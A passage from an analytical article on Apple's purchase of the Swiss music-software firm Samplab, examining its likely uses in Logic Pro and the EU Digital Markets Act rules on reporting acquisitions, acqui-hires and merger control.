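Redmatica is a much closer match. This small Italian company made Keymap Pro and AutoSampler, tools for creating and managing the samples that software instruments play. MacRumors' *Apple Acquiring Italian Digital Audio Editing Software Firm Redmatica* traced the news to a bulletin that Italy's competition authority published in May 2012. Like the Samplab deal, this was an asset purchase that became public through a regulator, but it covered the business as a going concern, whereas the Samplab entry mentions only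 certain assets.

Logic Pro now has a plug-in called Auto Sampler, and the 13.0 release notes list a fix for a crash involving it. The name makes a link to Redmatica likely, but it also describes what such a tool does, so another team could have chosen it independently.

The third purchase, of AI Music, has not clearly led to any public product or feature. AI Music was a British company with about two dozen employees, and its software generated soundtracks that changed with the listener's situation, such as a runner's heartbeat. When Apple bought it in 2022, MacRumors' *Apple Acquires AI Music Startup That Can Generate Dynamic Soundtracks* suggested that the technology might suit Fitness+, Apple's workout service, or slideshows in Photos.

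Session Players are the closest feature in Logic Pro, since they also generate music on request. But Apple said its sound designers developed the newest one, Synth Player, in-house. Former AI Music staff could have worked on it, but outsiders would have no way of knowing.

Of these three purchases, one certainly succeeded, one probably did, and one has produced nothing public. Three deals in twenty years are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that Apple is more likely to make visible use of a purchase when it buys a tool that musicians already use in production, which is also what Samplab made. A more recent deal outside music fits this pattern. By 18 November 2026, Apple had built the templates and effects of MotionVFX, a company it had recently bought, into its video editor Final Cut Pro, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Fall Creator Studio Updates Now Live* (2026).

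### Other explanations

Apple may mainly have wanted Samplab's employees. Samplab was tiny, Apple let its product close, and the entry on the Commission's list mentions job offers. Few engineers have built a working note editor, and Apple is reportedly expanding in Zurich, where Samplab began. On 2 November 2026, macprime, the site Rechsteiner writes for, ran a headline about a report of new Apple offices there with up to 700 workplaces.

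The offices are weak evidence about this deal. Even if Samplab had ten employees and all of them joined Apple, they would fill fewer than 2% of those places. An office in Zurich would make it easier for them to accept an offer without moving, but it doesn't indicate what Apple wants them to do.

Apple could have had reason to buy Samplab's assets even if it only wanted to hire the founders. The founders owned the company, and the company presumably owned the code. If Apple had just offered them jobs and they had written similar software there, it could have been unclear who owned the new work. Buying the old code and any patents removes that problem, even if Apple never uses them.

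Apple could also have bought the assets to hire the founders and still have had Logic Pro in mind, if it wanted them to build a note editor for it from scratch. The headlines would then be right that the deal was meant for Logic Pro, but wrong that Samplab's existing technology would be used in it.

Other coverage links the deal to Apple Creator Studio, the subscription Apple launched in January 2026. For $12.99 a month or $129 a year, it includes Logic Pro, Final Cut Pro, the image editor Pixelmator Pro, three smaller programs and extra features in Apple's office apps. KMUG's *애플의 창작 도구 인수, Creator Studio 강화로 이어질까* (2026), on a Korean Apple site, groups Samplab with MotionVFX and Color.io, a colour-grading tool, as purchases that strengthen the subscription. Engadget's *Apple acquired another company that could help build out its Creator Studio* had already linked the Color.io deal to the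 subscription in the same way. Rechsteiner adds the audio startup Huxe to the group.

Since Logic Pro is part of the subscription, this reading mostly changes who would get the feature. Apple also sells Logic Pro for Mac outright for $199.99, less than two years of Creator Studio at the annual price, so it has a reason to reserve attractive features for subscribers. It did so with the new assistant, according to MacRumors' *Paid $200 for Logic Pro?* (2026). But it gave the improved Stem Splitter to one-time buyers as well as subscribers, according to Rechsteiner's *«Creator Studio»-Updates* (2026). Note editing resembles Stem Splitter more than the assistant, so one-time buyers would have a fair chance of getting it, especially if it ran on their own computers.

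Apple could also use the technology in a different program in the bundle. It has already put an AI model from Logic Pro into Final Cut Pro, where the Beat Detection feature uses it to mark the beats of a music track so that editors can line up their cuts.

The last alternative is audio work outside music. Apple is investing in this area. MacRumors (2026) reported that Apple had bought Q.ai, an Israeli startup working on AI for audio, in a deal valued at nearly $2 billion. Apple's Studio Sound feature, which exists in several of its apps, reduces background noise in iPhone voice recordings. Samplab's engineers know how to separate overlapping sounds, a skill that also applies to speech.

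Samplab's product is less useful for speech, because cleaning up a voice recording doesn't require a program to find notes. A buyer interested mainly in speech would have had little reason to choose a company that specialised in chords, unless it wanted the engineers for their general ability.

If Apple releases a note editor for polyphonic audio, Logic Pro is by far the most likely place for it. It is much less certain that Apple will release one, or that this was the main reason for the deal. The known facts fit hiring as a motive about as well as they fit a planned feature.

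### What would tell the explanations apart

| Possible evidence | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Flex Pitch starts to work on chords, in both versions of Logic Pro | A purchase for Logic Pro |
| The same feature appears for subscribers only | A purchase for Creator Studio, or a feature that needs Apple's servers |
| Final Cut Pro gains tools for changing the notes or chords of a soundtrack | A purchase for the wider set of creative apps |
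| The founders turn up in a speech or general research team | Hiring, or audio work outside music |
| Several years of Logic Pro updates bring no note editing | Hiring, or a planned feature that Apple dropped |

A new note editor in Logic Pro would not prove that Apple had used Samplab's technology, because Apple may have been working on one before the deal. A quick release would suggest that it had. If the editor appeared in 2027 and shared Samplab's strengths and faults, such as clean results with vocals and poor ones with strummed guitar, Apple would more probably have adapted Samplab's models than built new ones.

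A patent application could provide a more direct link. If Apple filed one on separating the notes of a chord and named Fritsche or Hutter as an inventor, it would show that that founder had joined Apple and what they were working on. Patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after the first filing, so one filed in July 2026 would become public around January 2028. Either founder's job title on LinkedIn could answer part of the question much sooner.

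## The EU rule that made the deal public

Apple told the European Commission about Samplab because Article 14 of the DMA requires gatekeepers to report planned takeovers of digital businesses. The Commission publishes a short description of each deal. Without Article 14, the main public clues would have been a small firm's name change and a web address that led to Apple's site.

Apple has this duty for as long as it is a gatekeeper. It challenged its designation in court and lost on iOS and the App Store in July 2026, according to iClarified's *Apple Loses Challenge to EU Digital Markets Act Gatekeeper Rules* (2026). Winning on both would probably not have freed it from Article 14, because a company needs only one designated service to be a gatekeeper, and Apple would still have had Safari and iPadOS.

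### What Apple had to report, and when

Article 14 has five paragraphs, which Prighter's *Obligation to inform about concentrations* reprints in full. The first contains the main duty. A gatekeeper has to inform the Commission of any intended concentration (in short, a lasting change of control over a business or part of one) if the target or the merging companies do at least one of these things:

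- provide a core platform service, meaning one of the types of service that can make a company a gatekeeper, such as an app store or a search engine
- provide any other service in the digital sector
- enable the collection of data

Samplab falls under the second item. The DMA defines the digital sector as products and services that companies provide through "information society services", which roughly means services delivered online at a user's request. Samplab sold its software on its website and processed customers' recordings on its servers. The duty isn't limited to deals involving the services that made Apple a gatekeeper, so it applies even though music software has little to do with them.

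A gatekeeper must also report a deal whether or not it is big enough for merger review by the Commission or a national authority. The DMA applies wherever the gatekeeper is established, as long as it serves users in the EU, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)842*. Apple's purchase therefore appeared on an EU website even though Apple is American and Samplab is Swiss.

The gatekeeper must send the report to the Commission after the parties sign the agreement and before they carry it out. For purchases on the stock market, the reporting period starts when a public bid is announced or a controlling interest is acquired. The Samplab entry is in the future tense because the rule requires gatekeepers to report deals before completing them.

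Under the second paragraph, the gatekeeper has to provide at least:

- the companies involved, their fields of activity, and their yearly turnover in the EU and worldwide
- the value of the transaction, or an estimate of it
- a summary of the deal, including its nature and the reason for it
- the member states concerned
- for any core platform service involved, its EU turnover and its numbers of business users and end users

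So the price of the Samplab deal is unknown to the public but should be known to the Commission, at least as an estimate.

Under the third paragraph, if another core platform service passes the DMA's user thresholds after a purchase, the gatekeeper has two months from the deal's completion to tell the Commission. The thresholds are 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, so this would matter if Apple bought a popular messaging service, but not for Samplab.

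The last two paragraphs require the Commission to pass the information to the member states' competition authorities and publish a list of the reported acquisitions every year, while protecting business secrets. The national authorities can use the information to ask the Commission to examine a deal under EU merger law.

### Why the report was not a request for approval

The Commission did not clear the Samplab deal, and Apple had not asked it to. Some coverage of the list can give the impression that the deal was cleared.

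Under the EU Merger Regulation, companies with a large enough deal must notify the Commission and may not complete the deal until the Commission clears it. A first review normally takes 25 working days, and an in-depth one at least 90 more. An Article 14 report involves no waiting period, so a gatekeeper could sign a contract, report it and take over the business within three days.

| | Merger notification | Article 14 report |
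|---|---|---|
| Deals covered | Those above turnover thresholds, in any industry | A gatekeeper's takeovers in the digital sector, of any size |
| When the companies can complete | After clearance | As soon as the gatekeeper has reported the deal |
| What the Commission decides | To clear the deal, clear it with conditions, or prohibit it | Nothing |
| Highest fine for ignoring the duty | 10% of worldwide turnover | 1% of worldwide turnover |

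Samplab was far too small to meet the EU's turnover thresholds. Even the lower of the two sets requires at least two of the companies involved to each have a turnover of more than €100 million in the EU, and Samplab is believed to have had no more than ten employees.

For Apple, the 1% limit would come to just over $4 billion, based on sales of about $416 billion in its 2025 financial year.

### The form, and who wrote the public description

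Gatekeepers report their deals on a template that the Commission issued on 14 July 2023, before it had designated anyone. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission’s Template Relating to the Obligation to Inform*, a post on the legal publisher's competition-law blog, goes through its four pages:

| Section | What the gatekeeper provides |
|---|---|
| 1 | A confidential summary of the deal and a non-confidential one |
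| 2 | Information about the companies |
| 3 | Information about the deal |
| 4 | Information about any core platform services involved |
| 5 | A declaration that everything is true, correct and complete |

Parts of the template go beyond Article 14. The gatekeeper must describe the target's digital products and how they overlap with its own, the data the deal would let it collect, and other commercially relevant assets such as intellectual property. It must also list every country, inside or outside Europe, where the parties have notified the deal or should do so, with dates and the current stage of each procedure.

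If Apple filled in the template properly, the confidential part of its report contains much of what outsiders have been guessing about. The question about overlap is hard to answer for Samplab without mentioning Logic Pro, and the answer about assets would include any patents.

The public sees only the non-confidential summary, which the gatekeeper writes itself in up to 500 words. According to the European Commission's DMA Q&A page, the summary should identify the companies, their fields of activity, and the nature and rationale of the transaction.

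The public description of the Samplab deal is therefore Apple's own, including phrases such as "certain assets" and "certain Samplab employees". The Commission did not arrive at that wording by investigating. Apple described the transaction itself in 23 words. Reporters who had read the entry still had to guess what Apple wanted the technology for, so any rationale it gave cannot have been very specific.

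The fine of up to 1% also applies to incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, so Apple had good reason not to say it was buying assets if it was really buying the whole company. Being vague in the public summary is much safer, because as long as the confidential part is complete, Apple can give as little detail there as the Commission will accept. The assets may therefore include things the summary doesn't mention.

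### The four-month wait

Article 14 requires the European Commission to publish its list annually. In practice, the Commission adds entries one by one, "not earlier than four months after receipt of the information", and counts the entries published over a year as the annual list.

This is somewhat faster than the law requires. If reports arrived evenly and the Commission published them all on one day each year, a deal would stay unpublished for six months on average and a year at most. But four months is a minimum, and the Commission describes the arrangement as a goal, so it can publish an entry later without breaking a promise.

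Four of Apple's reports show that the Commission discloses little beyond the minimum. MacRumors' *EU Reveals Apple Made a Tiny Acquisition Last Year* (2026) gives the dates for invrs.io, a one-person company.

| Deal | Apple's report | Four months later | Entry published |
|---|---|---|---|
| invrs.io | October 2025 | February 2026 | Late February 2026 |
| Play | February 2026 | June 2026 | Late June 2026 |
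| SigScalr | March 2026 | July 2026 | 13 July 2026 |
| Samplab | 17 June 2026 | Saturday 17 October 2026 | Monday 19 October 2026 |

All four cases are consistent with a four-month wait. The first three are weak evidence because the press articles give only the month of Apple's report, so the wait could have been a few weeks longer. Samplab is much stronger evidence because publication came on the first working day after the four months had passed.

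That calculation assumes that Apple reported the deal on 17 June, which was only the most probable reading of the press coverage. The European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) makes this reading close to certain, because it explains that the Commission publishes each summary with the date of notification. A date that a reporter took from the Samplab entry would therefore be the day Apple reported the deal, not the day it was signed.

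The Commission does not seem to publish the entries in monthly batches either. Mendes noted that it had added Apple's deal with Huxe shortly before the Samplab deal, in the same month.

The Commission's page gives no reason for the four-month wait. The wait may be meant to protect business secrets, which Article 14(4) requires. It also gives a gatekeeper time to complete a purchase and move the staff before its competitors hear about the deal.

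Samplab's service had been closed for 32 days when the entry appeared on the list. Over the summer, customers could not have learned from the list why a working program was closing or whether it might return under another name.

The delay applies only to the public. Article 14 sets no waiting period for passing a report to the national authorities, so they could have known about Samplab while the service was still running. Because of the delay, the public list is always at least four months out of date. A reader who checked it on 2 December 2026 could not have expected to find deals that gatekeepers had reported since early August.

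### What authorities can do with a report

According to Wolters Kluwer, the recitals of the DMA, which explain the purpose of its articles, give four uses for the reports. The Commission can use them when it reviews whether a company should remain a gatekeeper, which it must do at least every three years, and to update the list of services for which a gatekeeper is designated. The reports also help the Commission follow how open digital markets are to newcomers, and they give national authorities the information they need to refer a deal to the Commission.

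The first two uses hardly apply to Samplab, since buying a note editor with a tiny staff does not change Apple's position in operating systems or app stores. The third applies to Samplab as one of many deals. Only the fourth, referral, could have led to a review of the deal itself. Since a 2024 court ruling, national authorities can refer a deal only if they have the power to review it under their own law.

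So far this route has produced very little. Carugati (2025), in *Digital Competition’s Submission to the Commission Public Consultation*, counted 25 deals that gatekeepers had reported by July 2025. Only Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision had gone through EU merger review, and that review began in September 2022, before the DMA applied to Microsoft. The Commission does not explain why it doesn't review the other deals. Carugati thinks most were too small, or that no member state was worried about them.

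In the 2023 Towercast case, the EU's Court of Justice held that national authorities can examine a completed takeover as a possible abuse of a dominant position, even if it was too small for merger review. Wolters Kluwer suggests that Article 14 reports could bring such cases to their attention. An authority would have to show that the buyer was already dominant and that the deal substantially impeded competition. That would be difficult in Samplab's case because Melodyne and other note editors are still on sale.

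The DMA does contain a power to ban acquisitions, in Article 18, but the Commission can use it only as a response to other breaches. It works in stages:

1. The Commission issues at least three decisions within eight years that the same gatekeeper has broken the DMA's rules of conduct.
2. It opens an investigation into systematic non-compliance.
3. It finds that the gatekeeper has also maintained, strengthened or extended its position.
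4. It imposes remedies, which can include a temporary ban on takeovers in the services that the breaches affected.

Apple was some way from this in spring 2026. The Commission had issued one such decision against it, in April 2025, and fined it €500 million for restricting how app developers could direct customers to offers outside the App Store. A second case, about Apple's terms for rival app stores, was still open in March 2026, according to the Commission's annual report.

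Failing to report a deal under Article 14 would not count towards the three decisions, because those concern breaches of the rules of conduct in Articles 5, 6 and 7. A ban for App Store breaches would not obviously extend to music software for the Mac. Article 18 could make Apple more careful about how it treats app developers, but the Commission could not use it to stop the Samplab deal.

### How many deals gatekeepers have reported

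By the end of 2025 the Commission had received 55 reports, according to the same annual report:

| Year | Reports received |
|---|---|
| 2023 (from September) | 3 |
| 2024 | 16 |
| 2025 | 36 |

The figures are not broken down by company. With seven gatekeepers at the end of 2025 (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft), the average for that year is about five deals each, but some may have reported far more than others. The Commission mentions Google and Amazon as buyers in deals aimed at hiring talent.

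The number of reports more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. AI deals were common in 2025, and several of that year's reports concerned acqui-hires, as some had in 2024. The Samplab deal would have fitted both descriptions. Part of the increase could also come from gatekeepers reporting deals they would earlier have considered outside the rule. Whether an acqui-hire counts as a concentration depends on the case, and a cautious lawyer would rather report a deal unnecessarily than risk a fine.

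The four-month wait makes such an increase hard for outsiders to see. The Commission had received 19 reports by the end of 2024, so Carugati's total of 25 in July 2025 included only six from that year. The final number for 2025 was six times that. If his count came from the public list, it would have missed almost everything gatekeepers had reported since March.

### Whether the rule works

Article 14 works reasonably well as a source of information. Carugati concludes that gatekeepers submit what they have to. The list has revealed a series of deals that the buyers had not announced, some as small as a single employee and some assets. A regulator or competitor can learn very little from one such purchase, but several dozen together can show where the largest platforms are investing, which the European Commission cites as one of the rule's benefits.

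Critics can fairly object that the information is published late and contains little detail. The Samplab entry appeared after the product had closed and did not identify any of the assets. The Commission could improve this without new legislation, since the four-month minimum is its own practice and it wrote the template. For instance, it could require the public summary to state whether a product will continue, which would reveal little that customers don't soon learn anyway.

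Article 14 covers only changes of control, so a gatekeeper can buy a minority stake in an AI company without reporting it. The French competition authority has recommended that gatekeepers reporting a takeover also have to list their minority investments in the same sector. Carugati considers this legally feasible because the DMA lets the Commission specify what a report must contain.

A more basic objection is that the rule does not block any deals. Some scholars, including Mario Mariniello in a paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, want to turn the duty to inform into a duty to notify. In early 2025 the French authority consulted on a similar national duty for companies such as the DMA's gatekeepers. Critics warned that it would clash with the DMA and burden the companies and the authority with reviews of harmless deals. The authority dropped the idea by April but kept a separate proposal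 for a power to call in individual deals below the usual thresholds.

Carugati sides with the critics, arguing that a national duty of this kind would be disproportionate because most acquisitions by gatekeepers have not raised substantive competition concerns. This evidence is weaker than it looks because no authority has examined most of these deals in depth. But Samplab also illustrates the problem with reviewing every deal. Officials would have spent weeks on a company with two registered owners and several surviving competitors, and would very probably have cleared the deal. A power to call in selected deals seems better, and reports under Article 14 would help authorities choose them.

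Gatekeepers' complaints about the DMA have mostly concerned other articles. Wolters Kluwer makes the best argument about the burden of Article 14, criticising the template for requiring more than the article does and doubting that this is proportionate. Listing every country with an open procedure could take considerable work for a global merger, but most of the form should be short for a purchase the size of Samplab. About five forms a year is not much for companies with large legal departments.

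Apple (2025) does not mention Article 14 at all in its 24-page response to the Commission's consultation on the DMA. It asks for the repeal of the whole regulation, which would end the reporting duty too. In case that does not happen, it asks the EU to repeal or overhaul four provisions that affect its products:

| Provision | What it obliges Apple to allow |
|---|---|
| Article 5(4) | Developers directing users to offers outside the App Store |
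| Article 6(3) | Users removing apps and changing default settings |
| Article 6(4) | Other ways of distributing apps |
| Article 6(7) | Other companies' products working with iPhone and iPad features |

In the same document, Apple also objects to sharing its plans for new features with competitors, which it says the Commission has suggested under the last of these provisions. A public list of acquisitions can also reveal plans, as the speculation about Logic Pro shows. Apple doesn't mention this, which suggests it finds Article 14 tolerable, or at least much less burdensome than the rules that make it redesign its software.

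The Commission has no plans to change the article either. Its first review of the DMA, *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), came out on 28 April, seven weeks before Apple reported the Samplab deal, and concludes that the DMA "remains fit for purpose and does not need to be revised". The Commission acknowledges that compliance costs gatekeepers money and promises to keep this in mind, but it is referring to the regulation as a whole rather than this article.

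Article 14 was a small part of the review. The DMA's questions for the review cover the list of core platform services, the rules of conduct and their enforcement, but do not single out the reporting of acquisitions. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), which contains the detailed evidence, has about one page on Article 14 out of more than seventy. The next review is due in 2029.

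## When buying assets and hiring staff counts as a takeover

Apple had to report the Samplab deal only if it was a concentration, meaning a lasting change of control over all or part of a business. Buying all of a company's shares clearly qualifies, while buying "certain assets" and making some job offers may qualify, depending on what the assets are.

### Four forms of deal

| Form | What the buyer gets | What the seller keeps |
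|---|---|---|
| Purchase of all shares | The company itself, with its property, contracts, employees, debts and lawsuits | The price |
| Asset purchase | The items on an agreed list | The company and everything not on the list |
| Asset purchase with hiring | The listed items, plus any employees who accept the buyer's offers | The company, often with little left to run |
| Licence with hiring | Permission to use the technology, plus any employees who accept | The company, which still owns the technology |

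The Samplab deal took the third form. The best-documented example of the fourth is Microsoft's 2024 deal with Inflection, the American company behind the chatbot Pi. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's decision, *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), sets out the terms. Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's team, including two of its founders. It paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, which left Inflection free to license it to others. Microsoft also paid Inflection and its shareholders to waive any legal claims over the hiring, increased Inflection's line of credit, and lent some of the engineers back for a transition period.

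Microsoft told the regulator that it had no reason to buy the whole company because it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and did not want a second one, Pi's users or another trademark. Both types of deal that include hiring let a buyer leave behind what it does not want. Apple seems to have left Samplab's subscribers behind, since Samplab itself refunded them.

### What makes a deal a concentration

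Article 14 of the DMA takes its definition of a concentration from Article 3 of the EU Merger Regulation, which the European Commission's *EU Competition Law* (2014) reprints. A concentration can arise when a company acquires control of a business "by purchase of securities or assets, by contract or by any other means". Control means the possibility of exercising decisive influence over the business, whether or not the buyer uses it.

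For asset deals, the important question is what the assets add up to. The European Commission's *Commission Consolidated Jurisdictional Notice under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2008), its guide to the definition, requires them to be all or part of "a business with a market presence". It must also be possible to link them clearly to some turnover. Three consequences matter for software companies:

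- Customers can be enough on their own, if their business moves to the buyer with them.
- Patents, brands or copyrights can be enough without any staff or offices, if they amount to a business with turnover.
- An exclusive licence can count if the activity that earns the money moves with it. A non-exclusive licence can never count on its own.

The notice covers staff in less detail. Its most useful passage is about outsourcing, where a company hands an in-house activity, such as IT, to a supplier. The supplier acquires a business only if it could use what it receives to serve other customers, immediately or after a short start-up period. For services, what it receives must include the know-how (for example, the relevant staff and intellectual property) and a way to reach customers, such as marketing facilities.

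By this standard, a team that moves together and brings its code, its brand and a way of selling to the public is probably a business, but an engineer who changes jobs is not.

### Applying the test to Samplab

The test has five steps in this case:

1. Apple has to be the buyer. The entry describes a purchase through a subsidiary, but the notice attributes control to whoever has the real power behind such a vehicle, so this step is met.
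2. The change has to be lasting. The notice normally assumes this for assets, because their purchase has no end date.
3. Samplab must have had a business with a market presence. It sold subscriptions to the public, so it had one. The size of its turnover is not public.
4. The assets must make up that business or part of it. The entry does not reveal whether they do.
5. If the assets are not enough alone, the staff must supply what is missing. The entry mentions "certain Samplab employees" but does not give their number or their jobs.

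The answer depends mostly on the fourth step:

| What Apple may have bought | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The code, models, name and web address | A concentration |
| The code and models, with the founders joining Apple | Probably a concentration |
| Patents only | Probably not, unless the patents earned money themselves |
| Computers or training recordings only | Not a concentration |

The first row fits the public evidence best, because Samplab gave up its name and its web address began to lead to Apple.

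The refunds are evidence against treating the deal as a concentration. If the subscribers' contracts stayed with Samplab, Apple acquired the means to make the product but not its sales. Read strictly, the notice could then imply that Samplab's turnover ended and never passed to anyone. This reading seems weaker, because it would let a buyer escape the merger rules by closing a product at the moment of purchase. The deal was probably a concentration, but the list of assets could still show otherwise.

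### What Apple's report proves

Apple's report is weak evidence that the deal was a concentration, because the threat of a fine gives gatekeepers good reason to report doubtful deals too.

Apple's report on its deal with the one-person company invrs.io suggests that Apple reports every deal that might need reporting. According to MacRumors, invrs.io developed open-source tools for research in photonics, the technology of controlling light, and ran a public leaderboard for comparing designs. The deal probably brought Apple little or no turnover, since the company had one researcher and software that anyone could already use.

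### Why Samplab was too small for a merger review

Even if the deal was a concentration, it needed a merger notification to the Commission only if the companies met one of two sets of turnover thresholds:

| Turnover | Main thresholds | Alternative thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, all companies together | Over €5 billion | Over €2.5 billion |
| In the EU, each of at least two companies | Over €250 million | Over €100 million |
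| In each of at least three member states, all companies together | No requirement | Over €100 million |
| In each of those three states, each of at least two companies | No requirement | Over €25 million |

Neither set applies if every company involved makes more than two-thirds of its EU turnover in the same member state.

Apple's sales far exceed the worldwide turnover thresholds, but at least two companies must each meet the EU thresholds. The second would have to be Samplab, and when only part of a company is sold, only that part's turnover counts.

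A Samplab 2 subscription cost about $120 a year. Even at one euro to the dollar, Samplab would have needed more than 830,000 paying subscribers in the EU to reach €100 million, including more than 200,000 in each of three member states. It had at most ten employees, so that would be over 80,000 EU subscribers per employee. Swiss customers would not have counted, because Switzerland is not in the EU.

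### Microsoft and Inflection

In 2024, the Commission took the position that even a licence combined with hiring staff could be a concentration. IEU Monitoring (2024) reprints the Commission's statement of 18 September on the Inflection deal.

The Commission gave two reasons. Microsoft had obtained everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in the markets for chatbots and for the large AI models behind them. Inflection had also announced, the same day Microsoft made the hiring public, that it would shift to building AI systems for business customers. Together, these amounted to a structural change in the market.

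This is compatible with the notice, which excludes non-exclusive licences like Microsoft's only when they stand alone. Microsoft also got the people who knew how to develop the technology. The UK regulator reasoned similarly under its own law. It found that AI models quickly become obsolete without further work, so the development team is the core of such a business. Acquiring a team with the relevant know-how, "even without further assets", might therefore be enough for a merger review in the UK.

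Like Inflection, Samplab left its market after the deal. Apple bought assets outright, whereas Microsoft only licensed them. The main uncertainty is whom Apple hired. Microsoft took almost all of Inflection's team, but Apple may have hired anyone from one junior engineer to both founders. A note editor also becomes obsolete more slowly than a chatbot, so Samplab's code would keep more of its value without the people who wrote it.

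The Commission never reviewed the Inflection deal. It fell below the EU thresholds, and the companies had not notified it in any member state. The remaining route to a review was Article 22 of the Merger Regulation, which lets member states ask the Commission to examine a smaller deal that affects trade between them and threatens competition on their territory. The Commission invited such requests in July 2024, and seven member states made one. All seven withdrew their requests in September after a court ruling in a different case.

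Two national authorities did reach conclusions:

- The UK regulator decided on 4 September 2024 that it had the power to review the deal, and cleared it. Pi had a very small share of UK chatbot use, had failed to keep its user numbers growing, and put little pressure on its competitors.
- Germany's competition authority also considered the deal a merger, according to the Bundeskartellamt's *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024). German law can cover deals worth more than €400 million even when the target has little turnover, and this one was worth more. But the target also needs substantial operations in Germany, and Pi had too few users there.

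The US Federal Trade Commission had opened its own review of the deal in June 2024, so acqui-hires were under scrutiny in America too.

The Samplab deal would not have met Germany's €400 million value threshold. Even if Samplab had ten employees, Apple would have had to pay more than €40 million per employee to exceed it.

### Illumina/Grail and the powers to call deals in

The ruling that ended the Inflection case concerned the purchase of Grail, which develops blood tests for cancer, by Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines. The Commission had reviewed the deal at the request of national authorities that had no power to review it themselves. Wilson Sonsini's *European Antitrust Bimonthly Bulletin* (2024) reports that on 3 September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission had no jurisdiction. According to Foo, the judges also ruled out the Commission's practice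 of encouraging national authorities to send it such cases.

The Dutch authority, ACM, was among those that withdrew. The Inflection deal fell below the Dutch thresholds, and ACM did not yet have the power to examine such deals.

National governments can get around this limit by giving their authorities "call-in" powers. These let an authority order a review of a particular deal below the usual thresholds if it sees a risk to competition. The authority can then review the deal under its own law, so it can arguably also refer the deal to the Commission.

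In 2024, Bird & Bird's *When does the hiring of another company's staff require merger control approval* listed eight EU countries with call-in powers: Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia and Sweden. A speaker quoted by MLex in 2026 put the number at nine, with another 12 due to follow in the coming years. If they all do, 21 of the 27 member states will have such powers.

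After the Illumina ruling, the Commission began encouraging referrals based on these powers, according to Weil, a law firm. Its main test case was Nvidia's $700 million purchase of Run:ai, a startup with software for managing AI chips. According to EU Reporter, Italy called in the deal, although Run:ai's revenues were negligible, and then referred it to the Commission. The Commission cleared it.

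Nvidia challenged the referral at the EU's General Court anyway. According to EUR-Lex's summary of the application, Nvidia argues that the Commission breached the Illumina ruling by accepting a referral based on "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary call-in powers". The dispute is over when an authority has the power to review a deal. The Commission can point out that Italian law gave the authority that power. Nvidia's best reply is that companies cannot plan around a power that an authority may decide to use after they have signed.

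At a hearing in March 2026, the judges asked why Nvidia had not challenged the call-in itself in the Italian courts (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn’t appeal Italian call-in*). A call-in that stands under Italian law makes it harder for Nvidia to argue that Italy lacked jurisdiction. If Nvidia is right, national call-ins would remain possible, but the Commission could not use them to take over a case.

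The Samplab deal could realistically have faced a merger review in the EU only through a call-in. But a national authority would have had to decide that Apple's purchase of a small company's note editor might harm competition, and none has announced a review.

### The new merger guidelines

On 7 December 2026, the Commission adopted new guidelines on how it judges mergers. They replace guidelines from 2004 and 2008 and apply to deals notified after 1 January 2027, according to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026). For the first time, they include guidance on "killer acquisitions", in which a buyer may be trying to shut down a product that a rival is developing. They also introduce an "Innovation Shield" for unproblematic mergers that involve research projects and innovative startups.

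The guidelines affect how the Commission reviews deals but not which deals it can review. When the Commission was about to publish the draft in April, the competition commissioner Teresa Ribera said, "We don't change the regulation", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission to submit revised merger control guidelines for consultation* (2026). The regulation sets the turnover thresholds and defines what counts as a concentration, so a deal like Samplab's would still be too small to meet the thresholds in 2027.

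The guidelines also do not make a prohibition likely for most companies that face a review. Over the past ten years, the Commission has approved more than 99% of the cases it reviewed, 95% of them without conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026).

### The worry about buying and closing small rivals

The argument against killer acquisitions has four premises:

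1. The small company competes with the buyer, or would have done so later.
2. After the deal, its product closes or its development stops.
3. Without the deal, the product would have stayed on the market.
4. The remaining competitors do not put as much pressure on the buyer.

If all four hold, customers end up with higher prices, less choice or slower innovation. This is true even if the buyer didn't intend it, such as when a company buys a rival only for its engineers and closes the product because nobody is left to run it.

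The Inflection case shows why the fourth premise matters. ACM reported concerns that Microsoft had eliminated an innovative newcomer. But when the UK regulator examined the evidence, it found that competitors could easily copy many of the features Inflection was developing, and that Inflection would have struggled to win their customers.

Samplab fits the argument only partly.

Samplab's stem and chord tools overlapped with those in Apple's Logic Pro, but its note editing did not, and as a plugin it made Logic Pro more useful. To compete directly with Apple, Samplab would have had to build a whole DAW, and there is no public evidence that it planned to.

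**Closure.** This premise holds. Samplab announced the end of its service within weeks of the deal.

It is unclear whether Samplab would have survived without the deal. It had released a new product, the Resynthesizer, a year earlier, so it was not obviously winding down. But it has not published its accounts, and its two founders, who had to pay for servers, might have closed the service anyway.

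Melodyne and other note editors are still on sale as alternatives to Samplab after Apple's purchase. But Melodyne costs far more than Samplab did, so hobbyists who could not justify its price lost the most.

Because Samplab never competed directly with Apple, the deal is better seen as a possible advantage over other DAW makers than as the usual case of a large company removing a rival. Samplab's plugin worked in other companies' DAWs and on Windows, whereas Logic Pro runs only on Apple's devices. If Apple puts the technology only into Logic Pro, people who use competing programs will have lost a tool that Logic Pro users get back. Apple's advantage would be small as long as users of other DAWs can buy Melodyne.

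Defenders of such deals reply that the deals reward people who build new companies. Few startups grow large enough to sell shares on a stock exchange, so founders and investors often count on selling to a bigger company. If authorities made that harder, fewer people would start or fund companies, and customers would miss out on the products those companies would have made. The Innovation Shield rests on similar reasoning, as the Commission wants to give startups and their investors enough legal certainty to grow, including through mergers and acquisitions.

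The part about founders applies to Samplab, since a sale may have been Fritsche and Hutter's best chance of a large return on about six years of work. The two founders were the only registered owners, so the part about investors hardly applies. The Swiss government grant also paid for some of the early development, which weakens the claim that the technology would not have existed without the prospect of a sale.

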